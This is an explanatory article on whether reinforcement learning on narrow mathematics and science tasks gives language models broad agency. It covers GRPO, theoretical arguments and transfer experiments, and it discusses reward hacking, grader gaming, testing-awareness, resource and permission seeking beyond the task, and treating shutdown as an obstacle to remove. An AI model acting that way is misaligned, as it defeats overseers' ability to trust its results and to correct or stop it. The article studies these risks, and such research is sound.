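# Does reinforcement learning on narrow scientific tasks produce broad goal-directed agency?

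## Outcome-based training and the four things called agency

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of writing. The model guesses the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the training software adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make better guesses more likely. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any document. Most developers then add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or by other models. Since about 2024, a further stage called outcome-based reinforcement learning has become standard. Developers give the model problems in mathematics, programming or science whose answers a computer can check, then adjust it so that whatever it did in its correct attempts becomes more likely.

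Training on narrow problems may have broad effects. A model that has practised thousands of competition problems might also have become better at planning in general, quicker to notice that it is being tested, or more inclined to collect access and resources that its task did not call for. AI safety researchers care about this because a system that pursues goals hard enough may use means that nobody wanted. It also matters in practice, because if scientific skill can develop without these other changes, people could have very capable scientific systems that are not general agents.

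### How the training works

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave one of the fullest public accounts of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with a long stretch of reasoning followed by a final answer. A simple rule compared the answer with the known one or, for programming questions, a compiler ran the model's program against test cases. Attempts also earned reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. Each weight update used the attempts at 32 questions, and after every 16 updates the updated model wrote new attempts. Over 10,400 updates, the model's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

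The update needs a number for how good each attempt was. DeepSeek's researchers had introduced their way of getting one a year earlier, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), under the name group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares an attempt only with the other attempts at the same question. If G attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

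where std is the standard deviation. Take eight attempts at one problem, of which two succeed (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0). The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the text of the two successes more probable and the text of the six failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Two brakes keep it from going too far: a limit on how much any one update can change a probability, and, in DeepSeek's version, a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

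Successes count for more when they are rare. With one success in eight attempts, the successful attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens often on hard problems. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that 43% of groups of eight provide no training signal if each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, and 66% provide none if the chance is 5%. Developers have since changed many details, but the core method is still in use. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a variation of GRPO with programmatic correctness checks, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses GRPO for its published baselines in training agents.

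How training assigns credit matters most for this question. An attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens, but it gets only one advantage. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) explains that this number multiplies the term for every token in the attempt. The decisive step in a proof therefore gets the same +1.73 as a false start that the model later abandoned.

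Habits get credit in the same way. Suppose that both successful attempts in the group of eight re-derived their answer by a second route before stating it, and that one of the failures did too. Re-deriving then receives a total advantage of 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9. A useless mannerism that appeared in the same three attempts would receive the same total. Over thousands of groups, such coincidences mostly cancel out, and training reinforces any habit that goes along with success, by an amount that depends on how closely the habit and the reward vary together. The designers need not have thought of the habit. R1-Zero wrote longer and longer reasoning as training went on, checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, though nobody had given it examples of doing so. Similarly, Mehta and colleagues, who trained a coding model, argue that an attempt that tests its own work catches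 more errors and scores higher, so they expect the advantage to credit the testing along with the fix.

Training can also teach a model unwanted habits. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. The extreme case is reward hacking, where a model gets the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

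This is a large part of why narrow training might have broad effects. Checking one's work and working out what a grader will accept are not specifically mathematical skills. But the update only makes a habit more likely after text that resembles the training text. The formula doesn't determine whether the habit will also appear in a conversation about travel plans or in a chemistry laboratory, so that has to be tested by experiment.

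In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model trains on attempts it has just produced, which researchers call on-policy training. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains it to imitate text from another source. *DeepSeekMath* isolated part of this difference by fine-tuning a small model only on correct attempts, drawn either from the original model or from its latest version. The two approaches worked about equally well early on, but the one using fresh attempts later did clearly better. On-policy training can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. In the same work, reinforcement learning made a model's most common answer right more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. *DeepSeekMath* interprets this as better use of existing abilities. That was a 7-billion-parameter model in early 2024, and it would be rash to extend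 the result to much longer training of much larger models. If it does hold more widely, a tendency that appears after training may well have been faintly present beforehand.

### From one answer to many steps

In single-answer training, such as training on mathematics problems, the model reads a question, reasons, and answers, and the episode ends. In multi-step training, the model acts, sees what happened, and acts again. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this contrast. Single-answer training has one state, the prompt, and one action, while multi-step training has many actions, some of which change the surroundings, and the model sees only part of the situation at any time.

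Repairing a code repository is the usual example. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the model has to inspect logs, run tests, edit files and submit a patch. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allows up to 200 rounds of this per attempt, with 16 attempts per task. Laboratory work can take the same form. *Aviary* (2024) offers training environments in which a model manipulates DNA constructs for cloning, answers questions from the scientific literature or engineers more stable proteins. In one simulated laboratory from *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), the model must find out whether a new method of measuring patient samples can replace an established one. It has a limited number of samples and chooses how many to measure and over what range. It then decides which data points to exclude and commits to a verdict at two medical decision points. A program checks the verdict.

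*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the same update rule applies when the single answer is replaced by a trajectory, the full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations. The calculation excludes text that came from a tool, since the model did not write it.

Credit does become less precise in multi-step attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem, reports that single answers run roughly 500 to 30,000 tokens or more, while multi-step attempts take 10 to over 100 turns. In one software-repair setup, the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the model makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and then dozens of good ones, and the attempt fails, all the calls get the same penalty. As *TRACE* (2026) notes, the final reward does not identify which turns made the answer more or less likely. Researchers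 have proposed many finer-grained schemes, most of which estimate the contribution of individual turns.

The two kinds of training therefore test the title question differently. Multi-step training rewards acting over time quite directly, because the model practises recovering from errors, finding information and carrying on after a setback. Some of that should carry over to other multi-step tasks. Single-answer training includes no such actions, so a rise in agency after it would be more surprising and more informative. There is some evidence that training without these actions can improve multi-step work. Nemotron-Cascade 2 reports that training on code repair without the tool loop also improved the model's repairs when it worked as an agent, although both the training and the test were software repair.

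### Four things called agency

*The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic when it needs less instruction from users on how to reach a goal, affects the world more directly without a person in between, behaves more as though it had an objective, and plans further ahead. On this view, a program that compiles a literature review when given only a topic is more agentic than a search engine. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead lists persistence, autonomy, goal-directedness and operation in open environments as the features of agency.

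These lists describe whole systems, and some items on them have little to do with training. For example, whether a person must approve each action depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in. Someone can change that requirement in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. Studying the effects of training requires properties of the model that can be measured before and after training. Four such properties are enough here, and researchers measure them separately.

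Multi-step planning means working out a sequence of actions towards a goal. In the simulated laboratory above, a planner reserves samples for the range near the medical decision points before spending the budget elsewhere.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. *Taken out of context* (2023) counts a model as situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. For example, a model analysing a scientific dataset might notice that the noise looks computer-generated and the question resembles a published benchmark, and conclude that it is being tested.

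Instrumental behaviour means seeking things that are useful for many goals, such as access, resources or continued operation. For example, an agent asked to fit a curve to binding data might obtain administrator rights on the computing cluster, which the fit does not require. Asking for more samples because the estimate is still uncertain is ordinary good science, so a measure that counted every request for resources would wrongly include requests that the task requires.

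Agency can also mean having goals that persist across tasks. For example, a model trained to make proteins more stable might keep steering its designs towards stability when later asked to make one more soluble. This is different from pursuing a goal throughout one long task. On long tasks, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that following instructions or optimising short-term objectives does not necessarily produce lasting pursuit of a goal, and it lists such commitment among the unsolved problems. Carrying a goal over into unrelated work requires more than persistence within one task.

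### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A second distinction cuts across these four. A capability is something a model can do. A propensity is something it tends to do without being asked. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability, the chance of success on a task only rises as the model's level θ rises past the task's difficulty b:

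P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a sets its steepness. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill-shaped curve where either too little or too much of the tendency hurts performance. For example, a reckless model and an overly cautious one both choose badly among gambles. In a laboratory, two agents with the same statistical skill might also behave differently, with one committing to a conclusion after two measurements and the other using up its whole budget on the first question. The researchers pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on traits such as risk aversion. They found that capability and propensity together predicted the models' performance better than either did alone.

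Goal-directedness itself can be a propensity. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. Most of the models tested could estimate a block's height from noisy measurements when that was the only task, but they did this much worse when it was part of a larger task. Without the separate test, a low score on the larger task would have looked like a lack of skill.

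Propensities are harder to measure. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) notes that they can emerge without anyone explicitly teaching them, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it act. *PropensityBench* (2025), which gives models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found little relationship between general capability and the tendency to behave safely. It compared finished models, so it does not show how any particular kind of training affected them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of measuring capabilities and propensities as nascent.

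Planning is mainly a capability. Situational awareness combines a capability, recognising the signs of a test, with a propensity to change behaviour in response without being asked. Instrumental behaviour and persistent goals are propensities, though acting on them also requires capability, since a model cannot abuse a permissions system it cannot operate. Whether this training produces agency is therefore several questions, which can have different answers. A model could finish a course of mathematics training as a better planner, slightly better at spotting tests, and no more inclined than before to acquire spare computing power. It could also gain little planning skill but develop a strong habit of looking for how its work will be graded.

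### What a clean test would need

A convincing experiment would train a model only on narrow problems, since otherwise any change might come from the other data. It would compare the model before and after training, with the same harness, and test it well outside the training domain on the part of agency in question. Ideally, it would also train a second copy on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning, to separate the effect of the reinforcement from the effect of the subject matter.

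Most evidence lacks at least one of these. The finished DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, was trained on conversational examples, with two rounds of reinforcement learning and a round of supervised fine-tuning that included writing tasks. Its developers also used reward models, programs trained to score answers, built from 66,000 pairs of answers ranked for helpfulness and 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. If R1 turns out to be unusually good at recognising tests, it will be hard to tell which part of its training was responsible. R1-Zero isolates the effect of reinforcement learning much better, but its developers reported mainly on mathematics, code and science questions. In their coding experiment, Mehta and colleagues tested a model before and after reinforcement learning alone, but all six benchmarks consist mostly or wholly of technical work at a computer, and none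 measures situational awareness or resource seeking. The test laboratories in *Openhagen Worlds* do not occur in training, but they belong to the same two families as the training laboratories.

Pretraining complicates even a well-designed comparison. *Taken out of context* points out that pretraining data includes academic papers, code and social media posts about how people train and test language models. A model can therefore learn a good deal about its own situation before reinforcement learning begins, and an experimenter who tests it only afterwards will wrongly attribute that knowledge to reinforcement learning.

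## Theoretical arguments for and against a link

Each GRPO update strengthens whatever correlates with success within a group of attempts, and a training run makes thousands of updates. One way to see where they lead is to work out which model would score best under the training objective. With a few simplifying assumptions, this takes only some algebra.

### How far training can move a trait

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, did this calculation to find out whether training on checkable answers would wear away a model's refusal of harmful requests. Nothing in the algebra depends on the trait being safety, so it works equally well for careful planning or a taste for extra permissions. In their picture the model first picks a path r, meaning a general pattern of reasoning, and then writes an answer along it. For a given problem, p₀(r) is the original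 model's probability of picking path r, and g(r) is the chance that an answer along that path is correct. Training seeks new probabilities p(r) that maximise

Σ p(r) g(r) − β Σ p(r) log(p(r) / p₀(r))

The first sum is the success rate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. This penalty corresponds to the one DeepSeek uses to limit how far the model drifts from a reference copy.

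At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one path to another brings no gain. That means g(r) − β log(p(r)/p₀(r)) has the same value for every path, and solving for p(r) gives

p*(r) = p₀(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each path keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its success rate. The optimum contains no new paths, because a path that the original model never took has probability zero and stays there.

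Now let s(r) be the chance that path r shows some trait, and write w(r) for exp(g(r)/β). Averaging s over the new probabilities and subtracting the old average gives

change in the trait's share = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the mean both run over the original model's paths. Cho and colleagues present the right-hand side as an upper limit on the size of the change, but the same steps make it exact. If the trait is commoner on successful paths, it grows. If it is independent of success, the covariance is zero and the trait stays put. They also prove a cruder limit for when nobody knows the covariance: the change can't exceed the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between the old probabilities and the new.

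Suppose half of all paths show a trait, and each path's chance of success is 0.6 with the trait and 0.4 without it. At β = 1 the two factors are exp(0.6) = 1.82 and exp(0.4) = 1.49, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 1.82 / (1.82 + 1.49), or 55%. At β = 0.1 the factors are exp(6) = 403 and exp(4) = 55, and the share rises to 88%. The cruder limit would have allowed a rise of 76 percentage points, twice the actual 38. A modest advantage can therefore make a trait nearly universal if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small enough.

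The 88% figure depends on Cho and colleagues' assumption that each path has a fixed success rate, whereas real training rewards complete answers, each of which is right or wrong. If training could directly raise the probability of every correct answer, whatever path produced it, the trait's share would stop at 60%, because 60% of the correct answers show the trait. A model can memorise the right answers to a small set of problems that it sees repeatedly, so 60% is the better guide in that case. With a constant supply of new problems, it mostly has to learn that one way of working succeeds more often than another, which makes 88% the better guide. By this reasoning, a large and varied set of mathematics problems should do more to spread a habit than a small one, even though both are equally narrow in subject.

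A trait also has to vary between attempts before it can correlate with reward. In single-answer mathematics training, some attempts sketch a strategy first and others don't, so training can reinforce planning. It can't reinforce acquiring permissions, because the episode contains none to acquire, or carrying a goal from one task to the next, because each episode ends with the answer. It can reinforce thinking about the grader if the grader has a weakness or an unstated requirement, but such thinking helps little if the question is clear and the check is sound. Multi-step training gives these traits more opportunities to affect reward. For example, an agent repairing a code repository might do better when it searches for extra credentials, and if it does, training will reinforce that searching.

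### From one prompt to another

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it leaves out any effect that training on one prompt has on responses to another. Take a prompt about travel plans, which the training never rewards. Every response to it earns zero reward, so every path gets the same factor and the optimal model behaves exactly as the original did. Cho and colleagues mention zero reward outside the target tasks as a way to make safety independent of success, and safety did hold up in their experiments. But the formula rules out broad effects from any narrow training because it treats prompts separately, so experiments are needed to find out whether such effects occur.

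A neural network has one set of weights for all prompts, so a change made for one prompt can show up on others. The drift penalty doesn't prevent this either, since developers normally compute it on the training problems. For a small update, calculus gives the size of the spillover. Suppose attempt y at problem x has advantage A, and η is the step size. Then the log-probability of some other response y′ to some other prompt x′ changes by roughly

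η · A · ⟨∇log π(y′|x′), ∇log π(y|x)⟩

Here π is the model's probability of a response. Each ∇ is a list of numbers showing how sensitive that probability is to each weight, and the angle brackets denote multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The total is large when the probabilities of both responses are sensitive to the same weights in the same direction. If a model uses the same internal process to check an integral and to check a train connection, training it to do the first will also make it more likely to do the second.

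Training can therefore strengthen a trait that does nothing for the score, if that trait shares weights with one that raises it. This makes a trait's irrelevance to the score weaker protection against its growth than it appears. Nobody can yet predict from first principles how strongly writing a mathematical proof and requesting server access are connected in this way, and most of the disagreement that follows is about the strength of that connection.

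### What a capable agent has to know

Another theoretical approach is to infer what an agent must have learned from what it can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach many multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. This model consists of transition probabilities, which are how likely each next state is given the present state and the agent's action.

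The conditions are strict. The environment has finitely many states, its rules never change, and there are always at least two actions to choose from. The agent sees the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and makes no random choices. Someone hands it goals, each of which is a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. On each of these goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. If all this holds, then somebody who can only watch the agent choose can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

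√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives a procedure for doing so. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent is offered two goals: either the door opens at most k times in the next 20 presses, or it opens more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them, and a competent agent chooses the likelier one. As k rises from zero, the agent's choice switches from the second goal to the first. If the true probability is 0.35, an ideal agent switches at k = 7, and dividing 7 by the 20 presses gives 0.35.

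For an even chance (P = 0.5), goals up to 50 steps deep and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.11. At 500 steps it is 0.03. Frequent failure has a fairly small effect, since raising δ to 0.5 at 50 steps loosens the bound only to 0.14. For an event that happens 1% of the time, the bound at 50 steps and δ = 0.1 is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may have no information about the event. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in random environments of 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that violated the assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

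*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the conditions. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half, and for agents that see only part of the state. The agent also needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original result required, because choices between two sequences are enough.

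A theorem by Richens and colleagues gives a reason to expect planning ability to extend beyond the tasks that produced it. They point out that learning a small set of simple goals can force an agent to learn enough about its environment to pursue, in principle, any goal there. This doesn't hold for an agent that cares only about the result of its next action, which can perform perfectly without any model of its environment. Single-answer training falls into this category if the whole answer counts as one action, so the theorem applies mainly to multi-step training.

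The proof by Richens and colleagues doesn't address whether an agent has goals of its own. It defines an agent as a function that takes a history and a goal and returns an action, and somebody else supplies the goal. An agent could satisfy every condition and still do nothing when nobody gives it a goal. Richens and colleagues also note that the proof shows a model is present in the agent's choices, but doesn't establish that the agent uses it to plan.

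The theorem also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. Consider a prover, a program that looks for formal proofs. It observes a proof state, which lists the statements still to prove and the available assumptions, and its actions are proof steps that a checker accepts or rejects. If the theorem applied despite the effectively infinite space of proof states, the prover would have to represent which steps lead to which proof states, but not that it runs on a computer or that people exist. Cifuentes makes a related point about goals that refer only to what an agent observes. In the extreme case where all states look alike, an agent can be optimal for such goals without any model of the underlying world. A prover that began as a language model is different, because it was pretrained on text about computers and people.

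### Hard problems and wanting

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks competence and goals are much harder to separate than this. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023), he defines wanting in what he calls the behaviourist sense, without any claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would reasonably start to talk about its goals.

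He argues that a long task in a complicated world keeps going wrong in unforeseen ways. A system that turns to something else at each setback will fail, so the systems that succeed are the ones that keep returning to the same target. This persistence already counts as wanting in his sense, so he regards wanting and the ability to complete long tasks as nearly the same thing. He also claims, with less support by his own account, that the target need not be the one that training rewarded. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. A system that is very good at removing obstacles would treat a person trying to switch it off as another obstacle to remove.

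Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky apply the argument to science in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow that fairly simple drug discoveries might be enough to cure Alzheimer's disease, but they expect that curing ageing would take a dogged and strategic system that works out what it needs to learn and designs its own experiments. They also cite OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which showed unexpected drive in a computer-security exercise. They attribute this to training on generic puzzles, not to any training in hacking. That is the kind of transfer at issue, but o1 went through several kinds of training, and one incident can't show which of them produced the behaviour.

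Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the best-known reply in the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. A system may be excellent at answering "Which action would get the most X?" without wanting X. One test is to ask it about Y instead and see whether it still steers towards X or applies the same skill to Y. Language models with tools already work around obstacles when prompted to, and a different prompt gives them a different target. Christiano objects that the argument for danger requires a kind of wanting that people can't redirect or test, while Soares's definition also covers the harmless kind.

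In the same discussion, defenders of Soares cited his earlier argument that nobody can write out a full research plan in advance, because each surprising experimental result may require rethinking the whole subject. On his view, research therefore needs a reasoner that interprets results as they arrive. A critic replied that people can consult the reasoner afresh after each result, and that training can work the same way. For example, a person might rate each hour of a six-month project by how sensible the actions look. The critic argued that a model trained on those ratings would more likely aim to impress the rater than to reach the project's final outcome. He conceded that training this way might greatly reduce performance. He also conceded that his reassuring conclusion would fail if most of an agent's power came from heavy reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people and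 from software that people designed. That second concession has become more important since he made it in 2023, before outcome-based training was standard.

The argument applies to narrow scientific training to the extent that the tasks contain surprises. A hard proof does have setbacks, such as a lemma that turns out false, and attempts that return to the theorem will succeed more often than attempts that drift. Persistence within a task should therefore correlate with reward, and on this point Soares seems right even for single-answer training. But the target changes with every problem, and a model that kept pursuing the previous theorem would do badly on the next one. Training therefore favours adopting whatever target the prompt names, which is far from having a goal that persists across tasks. A reviewer of the post adds, in the same thread, that a system can want both to finish a job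 and to act with integrity, and that the second can override the first when they conflict.

### Minsky's machine

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits Marvin Minsky with a thought experiment about a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The machine takes over all the resources of the Earth to build more computers for the task, even though its goal is purely mathematical and contains nothing hostile to anyone.

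The general principle behind the story is instrumental convergence. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, things such as resources and continued operation raise the chance of achieving a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this conflates the claim that power is useful for most goals with the claim that most agents will pursue it. Money would help with nearly everything Thorstad wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Minsky's ending requires a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that none of the leading arguments establishes it.

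Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, accepts the instrumental convergence thesis for systems that act on final goals, but denies that AI systems usually do so. A system can reason about goals without having any to act on. Evolution made survival the basis of every animal's abilities, because only animals that survived long enough to reproduce passed on their traits. Training a neural network adjusts its weights to improve its performance on tasks, and the score doesn't depend on whether the network continues to exist. In Drexler's example, training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. He accepts that models learn goal-directed behaviour from human writing and that reinforcement learning in an environment can also produce it. He regards these as contingent risks that developers can design around, whereas survival instincts underlying all of a system's abilities would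 be much harder to remove. *Goals Without Authors*, by the AI safety organisation LawZero, treats the risk as more serious. It argues that both main stages of training give models an implicit agency that nobody specified, in the first stage because they imitate people who are pursuing goals.

Neither Thorstad nor Drexler dwells on one difference between Minsky's machine and a model trained on mathematics problems. Minsky's machine has one problem and unlimited time, so every extra computer helps. Outcome-based training sets many problems and limits the length of each attempt, so a model that uses the whole attempt to prepare gets no reward. Such training favours using the resources at hand and then answering, at least until developers build tasks in which getting more resources is possible and rewarded. Proving the Riemann Hypothesis didn't require a takeover. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician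 at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's model Claude in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That doesn't refute Minsky, because his machine had no other goal.

Some researchers have tried to replace informal arguments with theorems. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments the agent fully observes, most reward functions have an optimal policy that stays alive and keeps its options open. The reasoning resembles counting the outcomes that each choice leaves available. Suppose switching off leads to one final state, while staying on leaves nine others within reach. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the best state for a given goal, staying on is the better choice for nine goals in ten.

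These results concern optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given reward function. Training doesn't produce optimal policies, only whatever policy its updates have reached so far. Turner himself came to think the original theorem was a misleading guide to real systems. Turner and Tadepalli later showed that a decision-making process needn't be optimal to seek power under most settings. It only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting, such as its goal, can direct it towards many different outcomes. This is closer to real models, since a model that follows instructions is highly retargetable. But neither training nor users select settings at random, so a result about most possible settings may not hold for the ones that occur in practice. For example, a laboratory that asks its model for a protein structure has set a goal that may take only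 ten minutes of computing, in which case gaining more resources would help little.

### What training leaves a model aiming at

If training does leave a model with something like a goal, that goal may not be the intended one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system does well in training by pursuing a goal that leads to different behaviour from the intended one in new situations. Thorstad recounts two of the standard examples. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and kept chopping at full speed in places where this destroyed the forest.

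Training can't rule out that a model learns to produce whatever the checker accepts instead of learning to find the right answer. On a mathematics problem with a reliable checker, both goals succeed on exactly the same attempts. They therefore have the same covariance with reward, and by the reweighting formula, training doesn't strengthen one more than the other. Which goal the model learns depends on which it was already inclined towards and which is easier to learn. The two goals lead to different behaviour only later, on a task where the checker is wrong.

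Thorstad replies that the examples come from very simple agents. He argues that a system trained on text about almost everything is unlikely to confuse keys with chests, and he expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as training becomes broader. He gave GPT-4o Russell's well-known case, in which a machine told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is fair evidence that the model understands the problem, but weak evidence of what an agent would do, since the model only answered a question. The argument about breadth also fits pretraining better than the reinforcement learning considered here, which comes afterwards and is narrow by design.

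Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of the trained model. This is the most influential argument against the once common assumption that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking systems more or less by definition. Reward is a signal that changes the weights, and it strengthens whatever computation came just before it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens its habits of recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. It strengthens the thought "this will bring me reward" only if the robot was already having it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that reliably goes with reward, such as reaching the bin. Evolution did not produce people who care chiefly about their genes, which shows that selecting for a thing need not produce agents that aim at it.

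The claim covers policy-gradient methods, including GRPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, records the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since acknowledged a more pressing difficulty with language models. The robot starts out knowing nothing about reward, but a language model has read about reward, graders and the training of language models before its first reinforcement learning update. It may therefore think about the grader in some early attempts, and if those attempts score better, training will strengthen those thoughts along with everything else in the attempts. Turner still expects that standard training won't produce a model that prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He classes the cheating seen so far,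 such as writing a program's expected test results into the program itself, as finding unintended solutions, which doesn't require an interest in the reward signal.

Even if that is right, broad effects remain possible, because a model that doesn't seek reward may still have learned to look for unintended solutions everywhere. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions a further speculation that training on well-made tasks with sound graders, without ever rewarding cheating, teaches a persistence that later leads to gaming when a task can't be done honestly.

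### Predictions that would tell the two sides apart

This dispute has been hard to turn into bets. In the discussion of Soares's post, one critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. He was 85% confident that, if AI could do this, a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. He admitted he had no measure of "tool-like" that the other side would accept, and someone replied that defining the term was almost the whole disagreement.

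This disagreement is easier to test if the parts of agency are measured separately. Better planning after mathematics training would be weak evidence for either side, because nearly everyone expects it. The sides disagree about whether persistence, resource seeking and resistance to interruption would increase too. If long-range competence and wanting are almost the same thing, these traits should increase together as models become more skilled, including on tasks very different from the training. Christiano and Drexler hold that competence and wanting can be separated, so a model might become much better at planning without becoming more inclined to seek resources it doesn't need.

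Soares's argument implies that a model trained to work around failed lemmas will also tend to work around a missing permission or an instruction to stop. His critics would expect the persistence to stay closer to the kinds of obstacles seen in training and to depend on the prompt. Researchers could turn Christiano's question into an experiment by training a model to pursue X, asking it for Y, and looking for traces of X in what it does.

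One could also train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a sound grader and one with a grader it can fool. If covariance with reward explains most of the gaming, the habit of looking for weaknesses in the grader should grow mainly in the second copy. If general persistence is the cause, the first copy should also start trying to game its grader once it meets a task it can't do honestly.

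The two sides disagree about how capable specialised systems can become. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anything without tenacity could match humanity's scientific output, while Drexler expects assemblies of models without lasting goals of their own to reach superhuman performance. A great discovery by a system that sees only protein sequences would support Drexler's view, but not decisively, since Yudkowsky and Soares already grant that some important problems may turn out to be easy in a way that doesn't require tenacity. The discovery would be stronger evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares if the problem had looked hard beforehand and solving it had involved many surprises.

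## Experiments that train on mathematics and test elsewhere

The spillover formula doesn't specify how much a mathematical solution and a response to an unrelated prompt depend on the same weights. The most direct way to find out is to train a model on mathematics alone and then test it on other things. Several groups have done this since 2025. They agree that some of what the model learns carries over, at least to programming, but disagree about how far. Part of the apparent transfer comes from the model learning how to present an answer.

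### Reinforcement against imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models, trained by other developers, with the models they were built from. Four of the twelve tests were mathematical, four needed reasoning about other subjects, and four needed little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. On the last group, all nine models listed as trained by supervised fine-tuning got worse on balance, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning got better.

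The audit can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting point. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models began as finished assistants, which had conversational skills to lose, while all six models trained by the other method began as plain pretrained models, which had a lot of room to improve.

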